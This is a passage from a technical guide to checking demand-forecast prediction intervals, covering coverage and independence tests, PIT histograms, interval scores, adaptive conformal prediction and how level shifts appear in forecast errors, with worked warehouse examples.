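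Christoffersen's test of independence compares the chance of a miss after a hit with the chance of a miss after another miss. From the record, the analyst counts four kinds of neighbouring weeks: n₀₀ (hit then hit), n₀₁ (hit then miss), n₁₀ (miss then hit) and n₁₁ (miss then miss). Let a = n₀₁/(n₀₀ + n₀₁) be the miss rate after a hit, b = n₁₁/(n₁₀ + n₁₁) the miss rate after a miss, and c the miss rate over all the pairs. The statistic is

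LR = 2 × [n₀₀ ln(1 − a) + n₀₁ ln a + n₁₀ ln(1 − b) + n₁₁ ln b − (n₀₀ + n₁₀) ln(1 − c) − (n₀₁ + n₁₁) ln c]

where any term with a zero count is zero. Again, a value above 3.84 fails at the 5% level.

Suppose 52 weekly intervals miss in weeks 30 to 34 and in no other week. Five misses are almost exactly the number expected from 90% intervals, so the Kupiec statistic is only 0.01. The counts for pairs of neighbouring weeks are n₀₀ = 45, n₀₁ = 1, n₁₀ = 1 and n₁₁ = 4. The miss rate is 2% after a hit and 80% after a miss, and the independence statistic is 18.1. If the same five misses were scattered with none adjacent, it would be 1.1. Clustering matters in a warehouse because safety stock that can absorb one bad week will be gone by the third or fourth. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test with a threshold of 5.99.

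The independence test has little power with one year of data. Three misses in a row and two isolated ones give a statistic of 3.81, which just passes. The test also suits only one-step forecasts, because the errors of forecasts made several weeks ahead overlap and so cluster even when the model is sound.

Seasonal demand causes a subtler failure. Suppose a product sells erratically in the last week of every four, when customers are paid, and the intervals miss in weeks 4, 12, 20, 32 and 44. The misses are never adjacent, so the record passes both tests. But the intervals contained all 39 ordinary outcomes and only 8 of the 13 in pay weeks, or 62%. Clements and Taylor (2003) showed in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data* that Christoffersen's test is inappropriate when the spread varies periodically, as it does over the day in share-index futures. They proposed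 a regression-based test and a modified version of the original. More simply, a planner can count misses separately for pay weeks, weekdays or seasons. Sound intervals would have only a 0.6% chance of missing five or more times in 13 pay weeks. The planner must choose the groups before looking at the misses, or some group may look bad by chance.

### Misses above and below

A 90% interval normally leaves 5% of outcomes above its upper limit and 5% below its lower limit. These two kinds of miss have different consequences. If a buyer orders enough stock to meet the upper limit, demand above the interval means that customers go without, while demand below it leaves extra stock that may sell later. If a help line rosters enough staff to meet the upper limit, demand above the interval causes long queues, while demand below it leaves staff idle. Most decisions based on a demand forecast depend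 on the upper limit.

If the forecast in the running example is always 5 units too low, demand exceeds the upper limit in 12% of weeks and falls below the lower limit in under 2%. A buyer who expects to run short in two or three weeks a year would run short in about six.

Over 52 weeks, sound intervals have 2.6 misses above the upper limit on average, and six or more in only about 4% of years. Six misses above the upper limit should therefore cause concern, even though six misses in total would not. The Kupiec formula also works for the upper limit alone, with p = 0.05.

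### Where each outcome fell in its forecast distribution

Counting misses discards most of the information in an outcome. In the running example, demand of 101 and demand of 117 are both hits when the forecast is 100. The probability integral transform, or PIT, keeps the position of each outcome. It is the probability that the forecast distribution gave to demand at or below the value that occurred:

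u = F(y)

where F is the cumulative forecast distribution and y is actual demand. For the five weeks in the first table of the running example, whose errors were +8.0, −6.6, +11.7, −5.6 and +1.5, the PIT values are 0.78, 0.27, 0.87, 0.30 and 0.56. An outcome misses the 90% interval when its PIT value is below 0.05 or above 0.95.

If the forecast distributions are right, one outcome in ten falls in each tenth of its distribution, so a histogram of PIT values is roughly flat. Departures from flatness have recognisable causes:

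| Shape of the histogram | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Tall at both ends | Intervals too narrow |
| Tall in the middle | Intervals too wide |
| Rising to the right | Forecasts too low |
| Falling to the right | Forecasts too high |

A year of weekly data gives an uneven histogram even for a perfect forecast. With ten bars, each has 5.2 outcomes on average but could easily have two or nine, so a histogram with five bars is easier to read.

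PIT values can reveal a bias much sooner than a miss count. If the forecast is always 5 units too low, the average PIT value is 0.63 instead of 0.5. Over 52 weeks, the average for a sound forecast has a standard deviation of only 0.04, so 0.63 would stand out. The same bias produces about seven misses in that time, which is within the normal range.

The order of PIT values matters, as it does with misses. *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1998) evaluates forecasts of a whole distribution by their PIT values, which should be both uniform and independent. Diebold (2018) later described this as parallel to two other results: the best point forecasts have independent errors, and the best interval forecasts have independent hits. A flat histogram of PIT values shows only that they are uniform. The histogram for a year could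 be flat even if demand ran above forecast all spring and below it all autumn.

The PIT also needs adjusting for products that often sell nothing. If a spare part has zero demand in 70% of weeks, a perfect forecast gives each of those weeks a PIT value of 0.7, and the histogram has a spike there. Analysts usually replace each of these values with a random number between 0 and 0.7, which makes the histogram of a perfect forecast flat.

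### The interval score

A forecaster can meet a coverage target with useless intervals. Suppose the interval is ±100 units in nine weeks out of ten, which is wide enough to always contain the outcome, and just the forecast value itself in the remaining week. That single value almost never equals the outcome, so coverage is about 90%. If the forecaster picks the single-value weeks at random, the record will usually pass the independence test too.

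The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval from L to U with nominal coverage 1 − α, the score is

U − L + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome lies outside the interval)

and lower is better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit outside costs 20. If the interval is 82.7 to 117.3 and demand is 110, the score is the width, 34.6. If demand is 122, it is 34.6 + 20 × 4.7 = 128.6.

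In the running example, long-run average scores for different strategies are:

| Interval around the smoothed forecast | Coverage | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 66% | 58.7 |
| ±17.3 | 90% | 43.5 |
| ±50 | nearly 100% | 100.0 |
| ±100 in nine weeks of ten, a single value in the tenth | 90% | 196.8 |

The correct 90% interval has the best average score. Scores from single weeks vary widely, so analysts should compare two methods over the same weeks. To compare products with different sales volumes, they divide the score by the average error of a naive forecast, which gives the mean scaled interval score.

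A forecasting method can get a good scaled interval score despite poor coverage, because the score also rewards accurate forecasts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on blood-glucose readings. ARIMA, a classical statistical model that predicts from recent values and errors, scored as well as or better than the best of five newer neural networks. But its stated probabilities were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 3 to 5 points for the networks. The score is useful for choosing between methods, but a planner still needs to count how often actual demand falls outside the interval.

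### What forecasting competitions found

Researchers have compared intervals on a large scale through the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis began in 1982 with 1,001 business and economic series. In 1987, Makridakis and colleagues examined the intervals from that contest and found that many more outcomes fell outside them than theory predicted. In 2002, Rob Hyndman and colleagues tested automatically chosen exponential smoothing models on competition data and found that nominal 95% intervals contained 71% to 87% of later outcomes.

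The organisers of the 2018 M4 competition asked entrants for point forecasts and 95% prediction intervals for 100,000 series. They ranked the intervals by the scaled interval score and also reported coverage. On average over the series, the two leading entries had coverage within about one percentage point of 95%, while most of the other methods had intervals that were too narrow. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, and the runner-up learned how to weight several standard methods.

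The M5 competition, in 2020, came closest to ordinary inventory control. Entrants forecast 28 days of unit sales at Walmart stores and gave nine quantiles for each day. A quantile is a value that demand should stay below with a stated probability. The organisers scored the quantiles with a penalty that, like the interval score, combines width with misses, so the ranking didn't show how often each method's intervals contained the outcome.

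### Large pretrained models

Since then, developers have released large neural networks trained once on many series from different fields. These models can forecast a new series without any fitting. That avoids having to build a model for each product, but it also means nobody has checked the intervals against that product's own errors.

Adler and colleagues tested five of these models on six datasets, including Walmart sales from M5, which they grouped into 70 daily series by store and department. The models forecast 64 days ahead. At each of nine quantile levels, from 10% to 90%, the researchers compared the share of outcomes that should have fallen below the quantile with the share that did, then averaged the gaps. On the sales data the average gap was 3.1 to 5.2 percentage points for the pretrained models, 10.8 for a neural network that the researchers trained on the data, and 13.1 for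 ARIMA. Two of the pretrained models had M5 data in their training sets, but these two had the largest gaps of the five. On monthly US patent counts every method did badly, with gaps of 15 to 26 points.

The comparison with ARIMA is doubtful. The study included pure random noise as a control, for which ARIMA should give almost perfect intervals. Instead, ARIMA's intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been, and their coverage averaged 24 percentage points above the intended level. Doubling the width of correct intervals would raise coverage by about 25 points. This looks more like a fault in how the study calculated ARIMA's intervals than a weakness of ARIMA, so the pretrained models' own results are more informative than their lead over ARIMA.

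In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) got similar results for near-central intervals when they tested their own model on 97 forecasting tasks. Its 80% interval contained 78.4% of outcomes with all forecasts pooled, and 77.7% with each dataset weighted equally. The second figure was lower because the predicted quantiles were too low on datasets with few forecasts. A retailer with a short test record might therefore see demand exceed the upper limit more often than the pooled figure suggests.

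Coverage was much worse in the tails. The released software produces no quantile outside the range from 10% to 90%, and returns the nearest one if a user requests a more extreme level. When Meyer and colleagues requested the 99% quantile, only 89.3% of outcomes fell below it. A buyer who stocked to that quantile, expecting to run short one time in a hundred, would run short about one time in nine. Extending the curve with a formula for the tails, without retraining, raised the share of outcomes below the quantile to 98.4%.

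*Beyond Accuracy* describes the pretrained models as generally well calibrated, but a broader study, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), found worse calibration. It tested 14 models on 55 dataset configurations without fitting them to any of the datasets. The average gap, pooled over all forecasts, ranged from 4.8 to 14.7 points. The worst model, Sundial, had 80% intervals that contained only 40% of outcomes. All three studies found TiRex among the better calibrated models, and both studies that tested it alongside Chronos-2 found TiRex better calibrated.

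### Results by horizon and by pooling

The studies disagree partly because they average differently. Adler and colleagues pooled all the days ahead in each forecast, so intervals that were too wide for some days could offset intervals that were too narrow for others. The 2026 evaluation measured the gap between promised and actual coverage separately at each step and then averaged. The result was larger than the pooled gap in 98% of the combinations of model and dataset, by 40% on average.

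One model forecast hourly traffic speeds in Seattle two days ahead. Pooled over all 48 hours, the average gap between promised and actual coverage was only 0.8 percentage points. Measured hour by hour, the average gap was 9.8 points, and at some hours it reached 38. A help line could have the same problem if its intervals were too wide at 3 a.m. and too narrow at 5 p.m. Its pooled coverage would look excellent, but the evening shift would be short of staff.

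Distance into the future matters as well. On 21 dataset configurations that allowed short, medium and long forecasts, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* gives these gaps, in percentage points:

| Forecast length | Average steps | Pooled gap | Average gap by step | Gap at the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 49 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 13.0 |
| Medium | 491 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 26.0 |
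| Long | 737 | 9.7 | 14.4 | 29.7 |

The last column rises partly because a longer forecast has more steps to take the worst from. The other two columns also rise, though they don't have this problem. Adler and colleagues also found that calibration usually worsened with distance, though on hourly counts of online reviews it stayed about the same up to 64 steps. When models forecast 256 steps by feeding their own earlier forecasts back in, their intervals were consistently too narrow. The intervals of two models that could forecast the whole period without doing this were not significantly too narrow or too wide.

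Averages can also hide errors that depend on the size of the forecast. When one model in the 2026 evaluation predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile, so the peaks it forecast were too extreme. A retailer could check for this by measuring coverage separately for weeks with unusually high forecasts, such as promotion weeks.

An analyst can partly repair such intervals without changing the model. If 90% intervals have contained only 77% of past outcomes, the analyst finds which of the model's quantiles did contain 90% and uses those instead. For one model's daily traffic forecasts, replacing the 5% and 95% quantiles with the 2.1% and 97.5% ones raised coverage on later data from 77% to 91%. Across the whole evaluation, a correction based on the earliest fifth of the forecasts reduced the pooled gap by 37%. It reduced the gap by step in only 62% of the combinations,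 because a single correction widens or narrows the intervals at every step together. Drawing the correction data at random from the whole period reduced the pooled gap by 67%, but a planner can't use data from the future, so 37% is the more realistic figure.

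## Prediction intervals that adjust to their own misses

Prediction intervals that an analyst has corrected once will go wrong again if demand changes. Conformal prediction methods build intervals from a forecaster's past errors, and adaptive versions change the width after every outcome. These methods work with any forecasting model, from exponential smoothing to a neural network. But they can bring coverage back to 90% while the forecast in the middle of the interval stays wrong.

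### Split conformal prediction

The basic method, as Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, takes four steps for a 90% interval:

1. Fit the forecasting model on one part of the history and hold out the rest.
2. Forecast the held-out weeks and record the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
3. Rank these n errors from smallest to largest and pick the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
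4. Use that error as the half-width of the interval around each new forecast.

The planner ranks 99 held-out errors by absolute size and picks the 90th smallest. If it is 17.3, every forecast gets an interval of ±17.3. Next week's error will be the 100th, and if it comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. This holds even if the errors don't follow a normal distribution, and however bad the forecasting model is. The rule needs at least nine held-out errors to give a finite 90% interval, and with exactly nine it picks the largest.

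The argument about places in the ranking depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the errors is equally likely. Nobody could then tell from the errors' values which came last. The errors in the running example are nearly exchangeable before week 21. Neighbouring errors are slightly correlated, but Stocker and colleagues show that such weak dependence lowers coverage only a little.

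A level shift breaks exchangeability because the new errors differ systematically from the earlier ones. In week 21, the error centres on +15 instead of zero, and the fixed interval of ±17.3 has only a 59% chance of containing demand. By week 26 the chance is back to 86%, because exponential smoothing has closed most of the gap. If the planner had instead estimated a mean of 100 once and never updated it, a fixed 90% interval would contain only 56% of outcomes for as long as demand averaged 115.

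Australia's electricity market moved to five-minute settlement on 1 October 2021. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, found that a 90% interval based on errors before the switch and then held fixed covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days.

### The adaptive rule

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed to correct the interval from its own results. The planner keeps a working miss rate, which starts at the target of 10%. After each outcome, it changes by

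new working rate = old working rate + γ × (target rate − miss)

where miss is 1 if demand fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is a small step size. The next interval uses the error at the position that matches the new working rate. If the rate falls to 5.5%, for example, the planner moves up the ranking to the error that 94.5% of past errors did not exceed, and the interval widens.

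The table shows the rule applied to six weeks after the jump, with γ = 0.05. In this example, the planner has a long record of earlier errors, with the usual standard deviation of 10.5, and ranks only those errors.

| Week | Forecast | Demand | Error | Working miss rate | Half-width | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 100.0 | 121 | +21.0 | 10.0% | 17.3 | miss |
| 22 | 104.2 | 112 | +7.8 | 5.5% | 20.2 | hit |
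| 23 | 105.8 | 125 | +19.2 | 6.0% | 19.8 | hit |
| 24 | 109.6 | 108 | −1.6 | 6.5% | 19.5 | hit |
| 25 | 109.3 | 119 | +9.7 | 7.0% | 19.1 | hit |
| 26 | 111.2 | 124 | +12.8 | 7.5% | 18.8 | hit |

The miss in week 21 widened the interval by about 3 units on each side, just enough to contain demand in week 23, which a fixed interval would have missed. Each hit then narrowed it a little. A miss lowers the working rate by 4.5 points and a hit raises it by 0.5, so nine hits cancel one miss, the right balance for a 90% interval.

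A larger step size makes the interval react faster to misses, but its width also swings more. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments, which included thousands of days of share prices. In the example, that step would have widened the interval after week 21 by only 0.2 units on each side. If the planner had kept the fixed forecast of 100 through the same six weeks, with γ = 0.05, demand would have fallen outside the interval in weeks 21, 23 and 26, and the working rate would have dropped to −2%. When the rate is below zero, the interval has to contain every possible value, so the planner would have had no usable interval for the next four weeks.

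### What the long-run guarantee covers

Gibbs and Candès proved that the share of misses approaches the target in the long run, whatever happens to demand. When the working rate falls below zero, the interval is infinitely wide, so the next outcome must be a hit and the rate rises. When the rate goes above one, the interval is empty, so the next outcome must be a miss and the rate falls. The rate therefore never goes far outside the range from zero to one. Since the rate is its starting value plus the sum of all the adjustments, that sum also stays within a fixed range, which is possible over a long run only if misses occur at about the target rate.

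For a rule that starts at a 10% target, the gap between the share of misses over T periods and 10% is at most

(0.9 + γ) / (T × γ)

With γ = 0.05 and 52 weeks, this is 0.37, so the guarantee for one year is only that the intervals will miss in at most 47% of weeks. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target takes 1,900 weeks, or more than 36 years. Actual results are usually much better than this worst case, but the guarantee is almost no use to a planner with weekly data.

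It also guarantees nothing about a particular week. Even the previous section's useless intervals, very wide in nine weeks out of ten and a single value in the tenth, would satisfy it. Li distinguishes an auditor, who wants 10% of the intervals in a finished quarter to have missed, from someone setting tomorrow's limit, who needs the next interval to have a 90% chance of containing the outcome. Li proves that meeting the auditor's need does not ensure that the other is met.

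The same gap can occur between products. If a company runs one working rate for two products together, one can miss in 19% of weeks and the other in 1%. A separate rule for each product gives each its own guarantee. Separate rules are harder to use for seasons. For the product in the previous section that sells erratically in pay weeks, a separate rule for those weeks would be updated only 13 times a year. It would be better to divide each error by the usual size of error in that kind of week before ranking it, so that the interval is wider in pay weeks from the start. Similarly, Gibbs and Candès found that, with share prices, the adaptive rule kept coverage much steadier when they divided each error by the volatility their model predicted.

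### How quickly coverage recovers

Stocker and colleagues compared the fixed and adaptive methods in a simulation. They fitted a simple model to the first 300 observations of each 900-observation series, took the errors to rank from the next 300, and tested the methods on the last 300. At the start of the test, the mean rose by one standard deviation of the noise, and they did not refit the model. Over 50 repetitions, the fixed method's coverage fell to about 0.84 against a target of 0.90, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near 0.90 with all three step sizes from 0.001 to 0.01. A method that keeps replacing its oldest errors with new ones also maintained its coverage.

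Two methods that gave more weight to recent errors also did well, which is hard to explain because the paper describes them as weighting only errors from before the shift. A third, which used just the last 50 of those errors, fell to 0.81. All these figures are averages over 300 periods, or nearly six years of weekly data, so they give little information about the first few months after a shift.

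On real data the recovery is less complete. Oancea (2026), in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, tested 90% intervals on 48 series, mostly inflation rates and other economic indicators, with a forecasting model that was not updated after training. Average coverage was 78.1% for split conformal prediction and 88.4% for the adaptive rule. Split conformal prediction fell as low as 52% on one series, and the adaptive rule was below 85% on 12 of the 48. The 28 inflation series all went through the surge of 2021–23, so they are closer to one severe test than to 28 separate ones. In Germany and Romania, a version of the adaptive rule that tunes its own step size reacted late to the surge and lost coverage during the transition.

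The delay comes partly from the rule itself, since each outcome moves the working rate by no more than one step. Several recent methods try to shorten it:

- If the date of a change is known in advance, the planner can discard the older errors and rank only those recorded since. Li simulated a very large shift, of five standard deviations, and measured how far the 50th interval's coverage was from 90%. It was 3.5 percentage points on average after a restart and 5.2 points for the best of five methods that did not know the date.
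- *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) uses a separate model to predict when the series will switch between states, and proves faster recovery if that prediction is correct.
- *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) resets the interval when recent coverage errors have built up past a threshold, which makes the interval's own record a kind of alarm.
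- Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recalculate all the past errors as if the current model had made the forecasts.

Knowing the date of a change usually helps the adaptive rule little. Li tested a restarted version of the rule on nine announced changes in power markets and at a central bank, and found a detectable gain only at the one large break. In the running example, a planner who knows that a new customer starts in week 21 would do better to raise the forecast to 115 than to restart the interval.

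Intervals can also be slow to narrow after a change. In one of Jun and Ohn's simulations, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed a quarter of the way through. With the same type of model, the ordinary adaptive rule covered 95.5% of outcomes with an average width of 4.13, while recalculating the errors gave 90.5% coverage with a width of 2.89. The ordinary rule's intervals stayed too wide because it kept ranking large errors that the model had made before it learned the new relation. The recalculation is computationally practical only for certain kinds of regression, which excludes most neural networks.

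Lead times slow the adjustment further. If a buyer orders four weeks ahead, the intervals for weeks 22 to 24 are already set when the miss in week 21 is observed, so it can first widen the interval for week 25. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that such a delay splits the rule into separate chains of updates, four in this case. Week 21 affects week 25, which affects week 29, while week 22 affects week 26. Each chain has only 13 updates a year, so the guarantee takes about four times as long to reach the same precision. Their simulations suggest that the effect of a delay depends on its length relative to how long past errors remain informative. A four-week delay matters little if conditions persist for a year, but a great deal if they change every month.

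### Good coverage around a wrong forecast

All these methods aim to restore the interval's coverage, but coverage can be correct even when the model is no longer valid. If the forecast stays at 100 once demand averages 115, a symmetric interval around 100 needs a half-width of 27.8 to contain 90% of outcomes, so it runs from 72.2 to 127.8. An adaptive rule with a small step would settle near this interval, and an auditor counting misses would find nothing wrong, even though the forecast is 15 units too low on average.

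The adjusted interval's upper limit, which matters most to a buyer, is also too low. A correct 90% interval would be 115 ± 16.4, with an upper limit of 131.4. The adjusted interval is much wider, but demand exceeds its upper limit in 10% of weeks instead of 5%, so a buyer who stocked to that limit would run short twice as often as planned.

Lade, J. and Kumar (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting*, analyse how much this widens the interval. A symmetric interval has to extend in both directions to cover outcomes on one side, so a persistent bias that is large compared with the noise adds about twice its own size to the width. In the example, the bias of 15 adds 22.7 units to a width of 32.9. This is somewhat less than twice 15 because the interval no longer has to leave room for misses on both sides.

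Their remedy moves the centre of the interval by adding an estimate of the bias to each new forecast. The estimate is a smoothed average of the signed errors, with a smoothing constant of 0.05. The method also subtracts this estimate from the past errors before ranking them. To avoid reacting to noise, it makes the correction only when the estimated bias exceeds half the median absolute deviation of recent errors (similar to the mean absolute deviation, but using medians). When nothing is wrong, it makes an unnecessary correction in about 3.5% of periods.

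Lade and colleagues tested this on simulated series whose level rose by 5 halfway through. A ridge regression, a linear model fitted once and never updated, was then about 4 units too low. Intervals from the ordinary adaptive rule had an average width of 8.67, compared with 5.50 for the re-centred intervals and 3.43 for an ideal method that knew the bias. A direct calculation for a bias of that size gives a width of about 10.6 for the ordinary rule, so the 8.67 probably includes some periods from before the shift. When the level and the volatility changed together, re-centring reduced the ridge model's interval score by 32%. Coverage in that test, averaged over both types of model in the study, was 89.8% with or without re-centring, so counting misses would not have shown the improvement.

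The benefit depends on the forecasting method. Re-centring made no difference for a model that repeats the latest value, which catches up with a new level at once. Lade and colleagues group exponential smoothing with this model and say that both lose their bias within one or two steps, which is too optimistic for a smoothing constant of 0.2. In the running example, 9.6 of the 15 units of bias remain after two weeks and 1.6 after ten.

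On three real datasets the corrected intervals scored 6% to 15% worse than the ordinary ones. The differences were not statistically significant, and none of the datasets had a known shift in the period tested, so re-centring has not yet been shown to help on real demand. The default settings are also slow for weekly data. With the fixed forecast of 100, the correction would start about six weeks after the jump and would take 14 weeks to remove half the bias.

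### Watching the width

An adaptive interval widens when its model fails, so the failure shows in the width but not in the coverage. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that after an abrupt shift in simulated data, the standard adaptive methods recovered their coverage mainly by widening every interval. Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* that the method that replaces old errors with new ones adjusts slowly to sudden changes, because it updates the width but leaves the centre tied to models frozen after training.

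A planner should therefore record the interval's width along with its coverage and compare it with the width when the model was new. For the fixed forecast of 100, coverage would return to 90%, but the interval would be 69% wider. To miss in 10% of weeks, a rule that ranks only the old errors would have to settle at a working miss rate of about 0.5%, which is also a sign that those errors no longer represent the model's current errors.

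A wider interval does not identify the cause of the misses. If mean demand had stayed at 100 and its standard deviation had risen from 10 to 16.9, the interval would have grown by the same amount, and widening it would have been the right response. The average signed error distinguishes the two cases, since it would be +15 after the shift in the mean and zero after the rise in standard deviation.

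Small biases are also hard to detect from interval width. When demand climbs by one unit a week, the 90% interval for the next week needs to widen by only 11% to cover the lag in the smoothed forecast. A width estimated from a year of weekly errors can easily be off by that much by chance. The interval for ten weeks ahead must widen by nearly 60%, so a planner who keeps intervals at several horizons should check the longest first.

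## How a change in demand shows up in the errors

A planner has to detect a change in demand from the forecast errors, and the effect on the errors depends on the forecasting method as well as on the change. After the rise of 15 units in the running example, one method's forecasts would stay 15 units too low indefinitely, another's would recover over a few months, and a third's would have a large error in only one week. A monitoring statistic cannot detect a change that the method has already removed from the errors.

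### A level shift under exponential smoothing

Mean demand rises from 100 to 115 in week 21. The forecast for that week averages 100, so the expected error, meaning the average over all the random variation that might occur, is +15. Exponential smoothing adds a fifth of the error to the forecast, which becomes 103 on average, and the expected error in week 22 is 12. The following weeks give 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1. For a shift of size d and a smoothing constant a, each adjustment removes a share a of the error, so k weeks after the shift

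expected error = d × (1 − a)^k

With a = 0.2, the error halves in about three weeks and drops below one unit in week 34. With a = 0.1, it doesn't drop below one unit until week 47. Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov (2025), in *Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors*, prove that the expected errors of this method always return towards zero after a shift in the mean, and do so faster when the smoothing constant is larger.

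The decline is hard to see in a real record. In the six weeks of demand used earlier to illustrate the adaptive interval, the errors from week 21 were +21.0, +7.8, +19.2, −1.6, +9.7 and +12.8. Five of the six are positive, but the errors do not fall steadily.

### The sum of the errors

Although each error fades, their sum does not. Since each error moves the forecast by a times its own size, the forecast moves over any run of weeks by a times the sum of the errors. Turned round, this gives

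sum of errors = (forecast after the last error − forecast before the first error) / a

This holds exactly for any demand record. The six errors above add up to 68.9. Over the same weeks the forecast rose from 100.0 to 113.8, and 13.8/0.2 is 69.0, which matches apart from rounding.

After a level shift of d, the forecast eventually moves by d, so the sum of the errors settles at d/a. In the running example that is 15/0.2 = 75 units. The sum reaches 44 on average after four weeks and 67 after ten.

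The sum of the errors is also easier to distinguish from noise than any single error. An error of 15 is only 1.4 times the usual standard deviation of 10.5. When nothing has changed, the forecast varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 3.3, so a sum that starts from a forecast of 100 has a standard deviation of 3.3/0.2, or about 17. A sum of 75 is 4.5 times that. Gardner uses this difference to explain why a monitoring signal based on the sum of the errors detects small shifts that a signal based on smoothed errors often fails to detect.

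The sum of the errors helps distinguish a one-off order from a lasting shift in demand. If demand is 15 units higher in week 21 only, the first expected error is +15, the same as for a lasting shift. The forecast is then 3 units too high and drifts back to 100, with errors of −3, −2.4, −1.9 and so on. Because the forecast returns to its starting value, the errors sum to zero.

### The same shift under other methods

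Many forecasts are a constant plus a weighted sum of past demand. When the level of demand shifts, such a forecast moves only by the weight it gives to the weeks since the shift, and the error is whatever remains:

expected error = d × (1 − total weight on demand since the shift)

*Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) derives this pattern for ARMA models, which forecast from recent values and recent errors. The simplest is the first-order autoregressive model, which suits demand that wanders around a fixed mean. Its forecast is the mean plus φ times last week's distance from the mean. Suppose φ is 0.6 and demand shifts from 100 to 115. The first error is 15. After that, the forecast is 100 + 0.6 × 15 = 109, and the error is 6 every week until someone re-estimates the mean. In general, a shift of size d leaves a constant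 error of d(1 − φ).

An alarm that checks one error at a time is therefore most likely to catch the shift in its first week. If demand has a standard deviation of 10, this model's one-step errors have a standard deviation of 8. An alarm limit of three error standard deviations, or 24 units, has about a 13% chance of catching the shift in week 21 and only about a 1% chance in each later week.

For a general ARMA model, the lasting error is the shift times (1 − the sum of the autoregressive coefficients) / (1 + the sum of the coefficients on past errors). *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level*, a 2016 paper on patients recovering from heart attacks, proves this formula, and Grundy and colleagues give an equivalent one. The lasting error can be larger than the shift. In one of Grundy and colleagues' simulated examples, the autoregressive coefficient is −0.8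 and the coefficient on past errors is 0.2, so the errors settle at 1.8/1.2 = 1.5 times the shift.

The table gives the expected errors after the 15-unit shift for seven methods. The autoregressive and long-memory rows are for products whose demand is correlated from week to week.

| Method | Week 21 | Week 22 | Week 23 | Week 24 | Week 30 | Sum in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed forecast of 100 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | no limit |
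| Autoregressive, φ = 0.6 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | no limit |
| Long-memory model | 15 | 12 | 10.8 | 10.1 | 8.2 | no limit |
| Exponential smoothing, a = 0.2 | 15 | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 75 |
| Nine-week moving average | 15 | 13.3 | 11.7 | 10 | 0 | 75 |
| Last week's demand | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Smoothing with a trend | 15 | 11.7 | 8.8 | 6.4 | −1.9 | 0 |

The error eventually disappears only if the weights add up to one. They do for exponential smoothing, the moving average and the naive forecast, but for the autoregressive model they add up to 0.6. Nikseresht (2026), in *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling*, calls forecasts whose weights add up to one self-healing. The long-memory model in the table is also self-healing. Long-memory models suit errors whose correlation dies away very slowly, and the one in the table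 uses Nikseresht's formula with a memory parameter of 0.2. Its error matches that of exponential smoothing for the first two weeks, but after twelve weeks it is still 7.8 units, compared with 1.0 for exponential smoothing.

After a level shift, the errors of any forecast whose weights add up to one sum to the shift times the average age of the data in the forecast. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, calculates this age as 1/a weeks for exponential smoothing and (m + 1)/2 weeks for a moving average of m weeks. Both are 5 here, so the two methods have the same sum.

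The last row shows a risk in monitoring the sum of the errors, which can return to zero after a lasting change in demand. Holt's method extends exponential smoothing with an estimate of the trend. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, gives a form in which that estimate changes each week by a second constant times the error. When only the level shifts, the trend estimate starts at zero and must end at zero, so the errors must sum to zero. With constants of 0.2 for the level and 0.02 for the trend, the method treats part of the jump as growth and overshoots. The errors are positive for seven weeks and then negative for many more, so their sum peaks at about 50 units and then returns to zero.

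Machine-learning models have no single pattern of errors when demand changes. Boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, can have a ceiling on their forecasts. *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (2026) found that none of its models produced a forecast above the largest value in its training data. If the busiest week on record was 128 units and mean demand rose to 140, such a model would be at least 12 units too low on average until someone changed it. Forecasting the change in demand instead of its level can avoid the ceiling.

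Large pretrained models take recent values as input each time they forecast, so they can adapt without refitting. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) plots a series of counts from a business process that fell suddenly. Two pretrained models missed the fall at first and then adjusted, while XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, did not, though this is only one series judged by eye. On economic data, *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that such models overshot as soon as a shock subsided and then corrected gradually. After the pandemic, their forecasts remained biased and their intervals stayed too wide. A pretrained model's errors may therefore change sign after a shock, as those of Holt's method do.

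### A new trend

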